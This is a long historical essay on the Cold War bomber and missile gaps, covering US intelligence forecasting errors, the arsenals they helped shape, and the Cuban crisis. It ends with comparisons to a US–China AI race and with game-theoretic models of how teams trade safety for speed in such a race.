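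In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence now focused on what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. A year earlier, his predecessor had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the US, and senators suspected that the administration had removed the gap by changing its method of estimating. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told them that the new estimate also reflected new evidence.

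Changing the measure did not help much, and the February 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was still about four or five times too high. Nobody in Washington knew what Soviet leaders intended, so analysts worked out what they themselves would want in the Soviet leaders' position. That estimate, published as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, starts from the likely reliability and accuracy of Soviet missiles and arrives at a programme of 400 to 500. This shows how many missiles a planner might need for a particular kind of attack on the US, but it is not evidence that anyone had ordered them.

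The forecast of 800 bombers came from similar reasoning, which the agencies explained in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957). They thought the Soviet Union needed a force that could strike the US and would have to rely mainly on bombers for some years, so they expected it to build them. They admitted that they had "no direct knowledge" of any plan to do so. In fact, the Soviets were content with a small bomber fleet while they developed missiles. The estimate of March 1956 had mentioned that possibility, but only as one of several reasons the forecast might need revising.

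### Gaps in the evidence

Analysts who expected a large Soviet missile force had to explain why nobody could find it. In early 1960, a working group examined about 95 possible Soviet ICBM deployment sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force argued that intelligence was missing the others, which was possible because U-2 flights had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union.

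Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's leading missile analysts, had evidence against the Air Force's view. From what American contractors had told the CIA about deploying missiles in the US, he worked out that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Activity on that scale would be hard to hide, even in places the U-2 had not photographed. But Inlow could not prove that no such activity was taking place, and the agencies did not lower their forecasts to match the evidence they had.

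They did give up the idea that the Soviets were rushing. In November 1958, a panel of outside experts expected a total of 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by the following summer. When the panel met again in August 1959, the Soviets had carried out only 25, and the panel described the programme's pace as "deliberate". It still thought that the Soviets could deploy as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

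Parkinson and Potter argue that the major flaw in the estimates was a mistaken belief about one rocket, the SS-6. The Soviets kept testing it, so analysts assumed they would deploy it widely. But its fuel had to be very cold and could not be kept in the missile for long, and each launch site needed a lot of equipment. In about 1958, Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a few and wait for the smaller SS-7. The SS-6 remained useful for launching spacecraft. Test counts had been a reasonably good measure of technical progress, but they were a poor guide to how many missiles the Soviets would deploy.

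Parkinson and Potter worked from the CIA's own records, and their account is fairly kind to the agency's analysts, but the documents support what they say about the SS-6 missile. When US intelligence agencies learned in 1961 that the Soviets had largely skipped the SS-6, they cut their missile forecast for mid-1963 by half or more.

### Khrushchev's boasts

Soviet leaders encouraged Americans to overestimate the Soviet missile force. In February 1959, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. The CIA accepted this as fact in papers written that year.

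The analysts had some reason to believe Khrushchev. After the missile test of August 1957, they had noted that such Soviet announcements generally reflected something the Soviets had done or were certain they could do. The satellite launches that followed made that record look even better. But a successful test is much easier to verify than mass production inside closed factories, and Khrushchev's record on tests gave little support to his claims about production.

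US intelligence agencies had already considered that they might be the target of a hoax. In their 1957 study of deception, they noted that the Soviets could gain from being overestimated if it led the US to overspend on defence or become too cautious in a crisis. The agencies thought it unlikely that the Soviets had inflated the count of existing bombers, because the Soviets had passed up easy ways to make it look larger. They were less sure about the forecast, where they could not rule out "self-deception", meaning that analysts misread evidence because of what they already believed.

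Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the US and Britain, told his handlers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM programme that hardly existed. But Penkovsky also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because the whole economy was working towards that goal.

### Service budgets and leaks

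The armed services were estimating a Soviet force whose size mattered to their own budgets. A large force would support the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and observed that these footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The table shows how many launchers each side predicted for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91.

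| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | Main estimate | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Agreed with main estimate | 75–125 | 250 |

The ranking of the estimates fits the services' interests, and it stayed the same as all the numbers fell. But those interests cannot explain why every estimate was too high. The Army and Navy had good reason to play down the Soviet missile force, yet in August 1960 they still expected 50 launchers by mid-1961, more than ten times the real number. In June 1961 the State Department's forecasts were higher than the main estimate, although it did not buy missiles. The shared error probably came from the lack of evidence, and the services' interests then influenced where in a very wide range each one's estimate fell.

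The Air Force also disagreed with the other agencies about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief, General James Walsh, accepted in February 1960 that the Soviets had no crash programme, but he thought they wanted decisive superiority over the US. The other agencies thought they would settle for a smaller force. Walsh's belief led to a higher forecast from the same evidence. He may have held that belief sincerely, although it was also convenient for the Air Force.

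These disagreements were supposed to be secret, but leaks and congressional hearings made them public. Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* describes how the Air Force alarmed a Senate subcommittee with reports that the Soviets were building heavy bombers faster than the US was building B-52s. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, later said that intelligence had overestimated Soviet production.

Press figures for missiles were even higher than the Air Force's. In October 1959, the columnist Joseph Alsop cited classified intelligence that the Soviets could have as many as 1,500 ICBMs by 1963. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963, in the estimate completed four months later, was 640. Readers usually see a leaked number without its footnotes and conditions, and they cannot check whether it is the main estimate, a dissent or a worst case. Leaks could also correct an error. Four days after the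 agencies made their large cut in September 1961, Alsop reported that the estimated maximum Soviet force had fallen from about 200 ICBMs to "well under 50".

### What the photographs showed and why Eisenhower kept them secret

Eisenhower had evidence that the alarm was exaggerated, but most of it came from U-2 flights, which violated Soviet airspace and which the US government denied. The Soviets knew about the flights and had protested after the first one, but publishing the photographs would have meant admitting to the flights and revealing how good the cameras were. In November 1956, the CIA began to circulate lower figures for Bison production without naming the source, so members of Congress who did not know about the U-2 had little reason to believe the new numbers over the old ones.

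Publication might have ended the bomber scare, but it probably would not have settled the argument about missiles. Bombers are large and sit at known airfields, and a few missions could show that most of the airfields had no Bisons. ICBM sites could be anywhere along a huge railway network, and the U-2 had photographed only part of it. The Air Force argued in secret that the missiles were in the places the U-2 had missed, and it could have made the same argument in public.

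On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Had the mission succeeded, it might have shown that the Soviets were moving to a newer missile and undermined the forecasts a year earlier. That summer, Eisenhower arranged intelligence briefings for John F. Kennedy, who had made the missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign and continued to use it afterwards. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy still believed in the gap, but an official who could not show him the photographs would have had difficulty persuading him.

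In August 1960, the Corona satellite programme returned its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union, which were less sharp than the U-2's but covered much more ground. In June and July 1961, analysts identified two ICBM complexes in Corona's pictures. They had also slowly pieced together news of an explosion at Tyuratam in October 1960 that destroyed a new type of missile, and later tests confirmed that the Soviets were developing the SS-7. According to a memo published by the State Department, estimates of Soviet strength in the summer of 1961 still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. On 21 September, the agencies settled on 10 to 25.

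The new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91. This time, the agencies had counted construction sites instead of relying on a hypothetical programme. For the high end, they assumed that the Soviets were building eight complexes with eight launchers each and would start four more by the end of the year. Those 96 launchers plus about 25 existing ones make 121. For the low end, they assumed only eight complexes and ten existing launchers, which makes 74.

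The method worked partly because the forecast covered less than two years. A launch site took about 18 months or more to complete, so the Soviets had already started much of what would be ready by mid-1963. The agencies declined to give numbers for later years. Similarly, an analyst can infer something about a company's next AI model from the chips it has already installed, but much less about what it will release several years later.

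### When the estimates were too low

Although the agencies overestimated some Soviet missile forces, the new evidence of 1961 supported their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of targets in Europe. It also suggested that Soviet planners wanted more of these missiles than the agencies had supposed. The Soviet Union had been building missiles in large numbers, but most of them could not reach the US.

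Later ICBM forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 1974, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared yearly US forecasts with later Soviet deployments and argued in *Foreign Policy* that US officials had systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s. His article challenged the common belief that exaggerated American forecasts had driven the arms race. If the US consistently expected fewer missiles than the Soviets built, it is hard to argue that inflated forecasts caused the American buildup in those years.

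The Soviet missile buildup shows why this argument had force. In September 1961, the agencies thought that a rate of 100, or "possibly even 150", new launchers a year would be feasible from about 1963. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963 and an estimated 1,527 by October 1972, the latter according to a CIA document on The Black Vault, an archive of declassified records. That is an average increase of about 155 a year over nine years, above the highest rate the agencies had mentioned.

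In June 1961, the Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 1,450 launchers by mid-1966. They did eventually pass that number, but years later than predicted. For mid-1965, the Air Force had predicted 1,150 launchers, while a later estimate published by the State Department was only 250 to 350. A forecast can be right about the direction of a rival's buildup and still be badly wrong for the years in which a government has to decide what to buy.

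Most agencies forecast too few Soviet bombers. In a follow-up to its 1962 estimate, the CIA put the total at 170 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers, and most agencies expected it to fall to between 110 and 140 over the following years. The Air Force expected it to stay at about 200, and the count in October 1972 was 195. But the Air Force had also expected a new supersonic bomber to replace the older aircraft from 1964. None did, and the total stayed steady because the Soviets kept flying the old ones.

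Wohlstetter's finding is consistent with the history of the bomber and missile gaps because it covers later years. Studies find large overestimates if they start in 1956 and underestimates if they start after 1961. His evidence does not show why the errors changed direction. Analysts may have become too cautious after the embarrassment of the missile gap, or Soviet leaders may have decided to build more after the forecasts were made.

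Wohlstetter's criticism helped bring about the 1976 Team B experiment, in which the CIA gave a group of outside experts the same secret evidence as its own analysts and asked them to reach their own conclusions about Soviet strength and aims. The outside experts argued that the agency had paid too much attention to counting weapons and had underrated Soviet ambition. Their argument was close to General Walsh's in 1960 and carried the same risk, that an analyst who assumes the rival wants superiority can take missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

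Team B's report was highly controversial. A 1979 review of that decade's estimates found that the agencies had overestimated how much the Soviets would modernise their facilities, but had been too slow to foresee how quickly Soviet missiles would become more accurate and carry more warheads.

Some errors were unavoidable because the Soviets had not yet decided what to build. In September 1961, the agencies wrote that there was a good chance Soviet leaders had no definite plan for the years up to 1966. The agencies expected Soviet goals to depend partly on how many missile sites the US built and protected against attack. In February 1960, they had similarly estimated that adding protected American sites would sharply increase the number of missiles the Soviets needed. American analysts therefore knew that their own country's response to a forecast could change the Soviet force they were trying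 to predict.

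## What the bomber and missile scares did to US and Soviet arsenals

Forecasts of a Soviet missile lead helped start an American buildup, but they don't explain its final size. President John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and within ten weeks of taking office he sped up two missile programmes. By autumn 1961 US intelligence no longer expected a Soviet lead, yet the US went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union later built an even larger ICBM force.

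### Bombers and Eisenhower's restraint

The US Air Force pressed for faster production of its new B-52 bomber after the Moscow air display of 1955, and forecasts of 700 or 800 Soviet heavy bombers strengthened its case. The US eventually built almost 750 B-52s. It had 555 in service in mid-1961, according to *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written that September, while the Soviets had about 150 heavy bombers and tankers. But the Air Force had ordered the B-52 before the air display, so the bomber gap can explain only some of these aircraft. It explains even less of the force of 1,125 medium-range B-47s still in service, because that programme was older.

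Eisenhower's response to the missile forecasts was more restrained. In 1959, his defence secretary, Neil McElroy, expected the Soviets to lead in ICBMs by perhaps three to one in the early 1960s. The administration still decided against a crash programme to build Atlas and Titan, the first American ICBMs. It planned to rely on bombers for a few years while it developed better missiles, as Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* explains. McElroy argued that the US could still retaliate despite a temporary shortage of one weapon. Time's *Atlas at the Gap* describes Air Force missile officers who wanted to fill the gap with more Atlases but had not yet persuaded their commanders.

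The administration could therefore predict a large Soviet lead in public without trying to match it. Eisenhower may have found this easier because U-2 photographs gave him private reasons to doubt the forecast. He also left his successor two programmes that could grow quickly: Minuteman, an ICBM that crews could launch within minutes, and Polaris, a shorter-range missile that submarines could fire underwater.

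### Kennedy's first months

As a senator, Kennedy warned in August 1958 that the US was approaching a dangerous "missile-lag period", with the most critical years from 1960 to 1964 (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*). He accepted that the US would still have enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union, but doubted that enough of them would survive a surprise attack. Three weeks before the 1960 election, he told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that American strength had been "slipping" relative to the Soviet Union's (*Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention*).

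On 30 January 1961, ten days after his inauguration, Kennedy ordered faster production of Polaris. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of McNamara, describes this as the quickest way to fix the missile gap. On 28 March, Kennedy announced a second acceleration, to 29 submarines carrying 464 missiles. A witness told Congress in *Missile Hearings* (1961) that the same message added 150 Minutemen but cancelled two planned Titan squadrons and postponed a mobile Minuteman. A budget review published by the State Department's Office of the Historian proposed about $2 billion in extra defence spending for the next fiscal year, including $1.1 billion for strategic forces and air defence.

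By then, McNamara had questioned the gap in public. According to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, he said at an informal press session in early February that there was no gap, or that any gap was heavily in the US's favour. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, written at the time, gives a more cautious version, in which the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the US that day, but McNamara did not deny that they might move ahead within three years. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March they had concluded that the gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off".

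Gilpatric's recollection makes the evidence sound clearer than it was. In June 1961, the main intelligence estimate still gave the Soviets 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. McNamara's memorandum lists 42 American ones at the end of that month, so by the official figures the Soviets were ahead in ICBMs. The US was ahead overall only if its 80 Polaris missiles and its bombers were counted too. According to Day in *Of myths and missiles*, the definitive proof that no large force was hidden in Siberia came from a satellite mission in late 1961.

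The forecasts therefore explain the first increases well. Kahan and Long (1972) write in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new officials genuinely believed the US might soon fall behind. The January order also came before McNamara's remarks to the press. President Lyndon Johnson conceded in 1967 that before satellite photography "we were building things we didn't need to build".

### Why the US still built 1,000 Minutemen

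By late September 1961, uncertainty about the existing Soviet force could no longer justify a large American one. McNamara told Kennedy that the Soviets had 25 to 50 operational launchers and that their buildup was "not a crash program". He nevertheless recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles by mid-1967, with 900 in protected underground sites and 100 mobile. The US had not yet deployed any Minutemen, so it could still have chosen a much smaller force. It never deployed the mobile version, but it kept the total of 1,000.

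McNamara later called the decision a hedge, because the Soviets had the factories to build many missiles and might decide to do so. His own memorandum weakens that explanation. He wrote that the US would discover a larger Soviet buildup in time to respond. American factories would soon be able to make more than 60 Minutemen a month, and new missiles would take about 26 months from order to deployment, so the spare production capacity was already a hedge. Even if the Air Force's most pessimistic estimate proved right, the two countries would each have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964.

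McNamara's strategy gave him another reason to want a large force. After a Soviet attack, he wanted to be able to strike the remaining Soviet bombers, missile sites and other military targets while keeping enough weapons in reserve to threaten Soviet cities. His list for 1967 contained 1,350 to 2,200 targets, of which 400 to 1,100 were ICBM sites hardened to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. McNamara admitted he had no evidence the Soviets were hardening any missiles, but thought it was a logical next step.

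A forecast of Soviet missiles thus still helped justify the American force after the missile gap had gone. McNamara's target list implied that the Soviet Union would have roughly 500 to 1,500 ICBMs in 1967, and it had about 730. This forecast was much more accurate than those of the 1950s, although the American buildup may have helped make it come true.

The Air Force wanted far more, asking for 2,300 fixed and 300 mobile Minutemen by 1967. The services' plans, which also included more Polarises for the Navy, would have cost about $10 billion more than McNamara's over five years. He calculated that the extra weapons would achieve little. In his middle case for 1967, his force and the services' larger one would each destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities. He did not calculate what a force smaller than his own could do.

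Some people in the administration wanted that smaller force. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that the services thought the programme too small, while a number of Kennedy's staff thought it too big. *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* (Keeny, 1963) recorded that the Bureau of the Budget proposed fewer Minutemen that November and McNamara refused. The figure was still 1,000, though the missile gap scare had ended and intelligence had been better for two years.

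Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) disputes the official justification for the buildup and emphasises programmes inherited from Eisenhower, the politics of the missile gap and bargaining within the government. The total of 1,000 Minutemen looks like a compromise between the Air Force's demand and the smaller force that others wanted. But the services did not lobby as a bloc. For fiscal year 1963, the Air Force asked for 600 fixed Minutemen and no Polarises, while the Army and Navy wanted at most 100 Minutemen. McNamara chose 100.

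Kennedy would also have found it awkward to cut missile programmes soon after winning an election in which he had accused his opponents of neglecting them. Congress was not restraining him either, and Shapley records that it voted for three increases in 1961. McNamara's memorandum does not mention the campaign or Congress, but a defence secretary was unlikely to list political considerations among the military requirements.

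By December 1962, Kennedy was giving reasons for the buildup that did not depend on a Soviet lead. In the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962), he says it was meant first to deter the Soviets, and then to let the US attack them if they seemed about to strike, or at least reduce the damage they could do. He doubted that an American first strike could succeed without unacceptable losses.

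The missile gap scare better explains why US missile programmes grew quickly in early 1961 than why the US stopped at 1,000 Minutemen. Most likely, the scare made a large programme politically normal, and McNamara's strategy and his bargaining with the Air Force then kept it large. The documents do not show how many Minutemen the US would have built if nobody had predicted a gap.

### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

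On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric publicly rejected the claim that the US trailed the Soviet Union in missiles. He told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that after a Soviet surprise attack, the US could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use by attacking first. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* (1961) reports that Gilpatric also said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

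The administration was then confronting Khrushchev over access to Berlin. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric said he had been addressing both the Soviets and America's NATO allies. According to Kahan and Long, officials feared that Khrushchev would take dangerous risks if he thought Americans still believed he was ahead in missiles.

The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, responded by accusing the US of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack". Soviet leaders now knew that the US could count their few unprotected missiles and probably find them. Khrushchev had gained some of the political benefit of a large missile force, without paying for one, while Americans believed his claims. Correcting the false forecast removed that benefit and gave him a reason to acquire real missiles.

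Building enough intercontinental missiles to catch up with the US would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets. But they already had many medium-range missiles that could reach the US from Cuba. Kahan and Long argue that Khrushchev sent missiles there in 1962 mainly to improve the nuclear balance quickly and cheaply. The deployment would have doubled the number of warheads the Soviets could deliver to the US by ballistic missile.

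Khrushchev had other motives too. He said he wanted to protect Cuba, where a US-backed invasion had failed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey, and he may have hoped for an advantage in Berlin or greater prestige at home. Even Gilpatric, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, called the deployment an important tactical step but not a major strategic one. Kahan and Long had no access to Soviet archives, but historians who have since used them, such as Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, still give weight to both the defence of Cuba and the missile balance. The American buildup therefore probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision, but it is hard to say whether he would have acted without it.

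People also disagree about whether American superiority made the crisis safer. Naval History and Heritage Command's *More Bang for the Buck* credits the US missile programmes with resolving the crisis peacefully. Kahan and Long agree that American strength helped force Khrushchev to withdraw, but argue that Kennedy's early pursuit of superiority had helped cause the crisis. Both can be true, in which case the missile buildup made the crisis more likely and then helped end it.

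### The Soviet buildup

After withdrawing from Cuba, Khrushchev deployed the SS-7 missile faster and kept developing newer types, but he still refused to pay for a massive programme. His successors, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, took over in October 1964 and approved such a programme in early 1965. The Soviet ICBM force grew from about 200 in late 1964 to 340 in 1966 and 730 in 1967.

The table compares the two ICBM forces. It leaves out bombers and submarines, in which the US had a large lead for most of the period.

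| Year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 42 | 4 |
| 1963 | 363 (planned in 1961) | 91 |
| 1964 | 849 (planned in 1961) | About 200 |
| 1967 | 1,000 Minutemen | 730 |
| 1972 | 1,054 (planned in the 1960s) | 1,527 |

Kahan and Long think that the retreat from Cuba strengthened the Soviet wish for parity. The US expanded first and the Soviets followed, which fits their view. But Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to expand. The Soviet spy Penkovsky warned in 1961, before the US deployed its first Minuteman, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Khrushchev's critics in the Kremlin wanted a larger programme, and his reluctance to spend more on the military contributed to his fall. Kahan and Long also mention bureaucratic pressures and a possible Soviet wish to be able to destroy American missiles in a first strike.

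The American buildup explains why the Soviets tried to catch up better than it explains why they kept building after they had caught up. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, the US planned to hold its force at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles from 1968 to 1972, but the Soviets went well past the American number of ICBMs. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021) disputes the claim that American restraint leads rivals to hold back. In a related publication, the institute notes that supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had expected it to end further Soviet ICBM deployments.

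That is good evidence against expecting the Soviets to copy every American pause. It is weaker evidence on whether an American buildup encouraged a Soviet one. The US was also still competing when it stopped adding missiles. In 1965, it decided to buy missiles that could each carry several warheads, partly because it feared the Soviets would build a large missile defence. Kahan and Long suggest that Soviet planners saw those warheads and American missile defences as a future threat to their ability to retaliate.

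In 1961, McNamara planned to cut annual funding for US long-range nuclear forces from $9.3 billion in fiscal year 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967, and the number of bombers from 1,720 to 710. This supports Wohlstetter's (1974) view that missile programmes replaced older weapons instead of simply adding to them. The missile gap could still have set off one burst of building in 1961, even if later forecasts were too low, as Wohlstetter found.

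McNamara came to worry about how each side reacted to the other. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he defended planning for a "worst plausible case", but Time's *The Missing Card* quotes him warning in the same speech of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development of new nuclear weapons.

### How much of the forecast came true

Like Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, the missile gap started from a false belief. In mid-1962, the Soviets had only a few dozen ICBM launchers. The forecast led to the American increases of early 1961 but only partly explains the final force of 1,000 Minutemen. The American force plausibly led to the Soviet one, but this is disputed because the Soviets might have built a large force anyway.

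The Soviet force did eventually grow to about the size Americans had first feared. It passed 500 ICBMs between 1966 and 1967, about five years after the agencies had thought it might. By 1972 it was about as large as the columnist Joseph Alsop had warned it would be in 1963.

But the danger the forecasters described never arrived. Kennedy had feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack in the early 1960s. By 1967, the US had 1,000 missiles in protected underground sites and 41 missile submarines, so a much larger Soviet force could not disarm it. When the Soviet missiles arrived therefore mattered as much as how many there were. The American buildup may have provoked the Soviet one, but it also protected the US against it.

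### Comparisons with AI

Writers usually compare the missile gap with today's technology to question claims about China. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general worries that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. RAND finds the same fear of falling behind in current talk of gaps in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics and AI. A Washington Post column, summarised in CSET's *Decoupling the U.S. from China Would Backfire*, recalls that alarmists predicted 200 or more Soviet ICBMs when there were four. The column suggests the Trump administration may have been similarly exaggerating the Chinese threat to justify cutting economic ties, especially in high technology.

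The commentary *Do We Have an AI Gap?* applies the comparison to AI and argues that by the time Americans learned the truth about Soviet missiles, "the money had been spent and the policies entrenched". The policies may have been entrenched, but much of the money had not yet been spent. McNamara knew how few missiles the Soviets had before the US deployed its first Minuteman, and he chose to continue the buildup. Better information may therefore not be enough to stop a buildup once it has political support.

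The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) treats the missile gap as a mistaken sprint for a new weapon, but adds that not all such sprints are mistaken. It recommends collecting more intelligence about what rivals can do and what they intend. Such intelligence would have helped in 1957, when analysts knew almost nothing about Soviet plans.

Others object to Cold War comparisons in general. The Cipher Brief argues that Washington's AI strategy repeats the atomic bomb and space races, and does not suit competition over a technology like AI. The Lowy Institute accepts that it would have mattered greatly if Germany or Japan had built the atomic bomb first, but is less sure that coming second mattered in the Cold War. If it is similarly unclear whether coming second in AI would matter, even an accurate forecast of a Chinese lead would not show that the US must race to prevent it.

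Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a related argument that does not depend on a false gap. Abiri accepts that Chinese models have nearly caught up and concludes that leads in AI are too short-lived to justify giving up safety rules. Critics who cite the missile gap, by contrast, usually suspect that the rival is weaker than people say. A reader cannot fully accept both arguments, because the first depends on China being close behind and the second on it being far behind.

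The comparison is also weaker for measurements of current AI than for forecasts. In 1960, almost nobody outside the Soviet leadership could count Soviet missiles. Today, anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models and test them within days of release, so a false belief about them should be much easier to correct. But forecasts of the models China will release in 2028 still depend on guesses about chips and plans.

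Herman, in *China Artificial Intelligence Cold War We're Not Fighting*, rejects the reassuring side of the comparison, arguing that the Soviets never had the scientific, technological or economic means to remake the world as they wished, whereas China does. China's companies have indeed produced models within months of the American frontier, while the Soviet ICBM force of 1960 barely existed. But a country that has the means may not plan to use them. The Soviet Union, for example, could probably have built far more ICBMs by 1962 than it did.

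## Models and experiments on how a perceived gap affects a race

A researcher with a mathematical model can change what one side believes about its rival, hold everything else fixed and work out what follows, which a historian of the Cold War cannot do. In the models described here, rivals who fear each other can take risks that leave both worse off. Those risks are greatest in some models when the two sides are close, and in others when one is clearly ahead.

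### The security dilemma

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis published an influential analysis of the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another country less safe. Missiles that a government buys to deter an attack also allow it to launch one. Its rival cannot be sure of its motives, so it buys missiles too. Both countries end up spending a great deal without becoming safer, even if neither wanted a war.

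In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on Jervis to describe a race between the US and China to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly everything) as a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by matching its rival's choice.

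Each country's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as based on a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The paper rejects that view, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race. In a true prisoner's dilemma, both countries would race regardless of any forecast of the other's conduct. A forecast can therefore start a race only between countries that might otherwise have held back.

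Beliefs about a rival's progress can matter in the same way. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government about to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. A forecast that put China further behind could reverse the decision by lowering the government's estimate of China's chances below 10 percent.

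### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum *μ* equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

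A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable *e* is enmity: at *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. For three cases that differ in what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

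In a race between two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, each expects to win half the time if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety and one considers cutting its precautions by a small amount *ε*, the cut would raise its chance of winning by *ε*/2 but add a risk of *ε* to the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe.

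If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that capability. Strong teams can take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway. The stronger team always wins, and the average risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. More safety than that would let the follower overtake it and still have some chance of building a working AI. When the leader's safety equals its lead, the follower can only catch up by taking no precautions, which makes disaster certain. The average risk of disaster is five in twelve, or about 42 percent.

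Learning a rival's capability makes close races more dangerous and uneven races safer, but the averages don't show this. If the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the risk is 25 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 70 percent when both teams know both capabilities. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, the same information reduces the risk from 10 percent to zero. Which effect is larger depends on *e* and *μ*. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

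| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know only their own capability | Risk if they know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher *μ* means that ability matters more than cutting corners, which lowers the risk in every case. Less enmity also lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk when teams have no information rises from zero with two teams to 60 percent with five.

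The finding that ignorance is safest has limited relevance to real companies because it assumes that teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In 2026, a company that has tested its own models but cannot see its rival's is closer to the middle case, where learning the rival's capability can reduce the risk (fourth row).

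The model can also help interpret "months behind" claims. Skipping all precautions adds one unit of capability. If full precautions would delay a company's release by ten months, one unit equals ten months, and a company with a seven-month lead can maintain a safety level of 0.7 at maximum enmity. If full precautions took only five months, the same lead would allow complete safety. The danger of a seven-month gap therefore depends on how long safety work takes, which benchmarks do not measure.

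### Luck, waiting and attack

In *Racing to the precipice*, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time at *m* = 6 and 99 percent of the time at *m* = 50.

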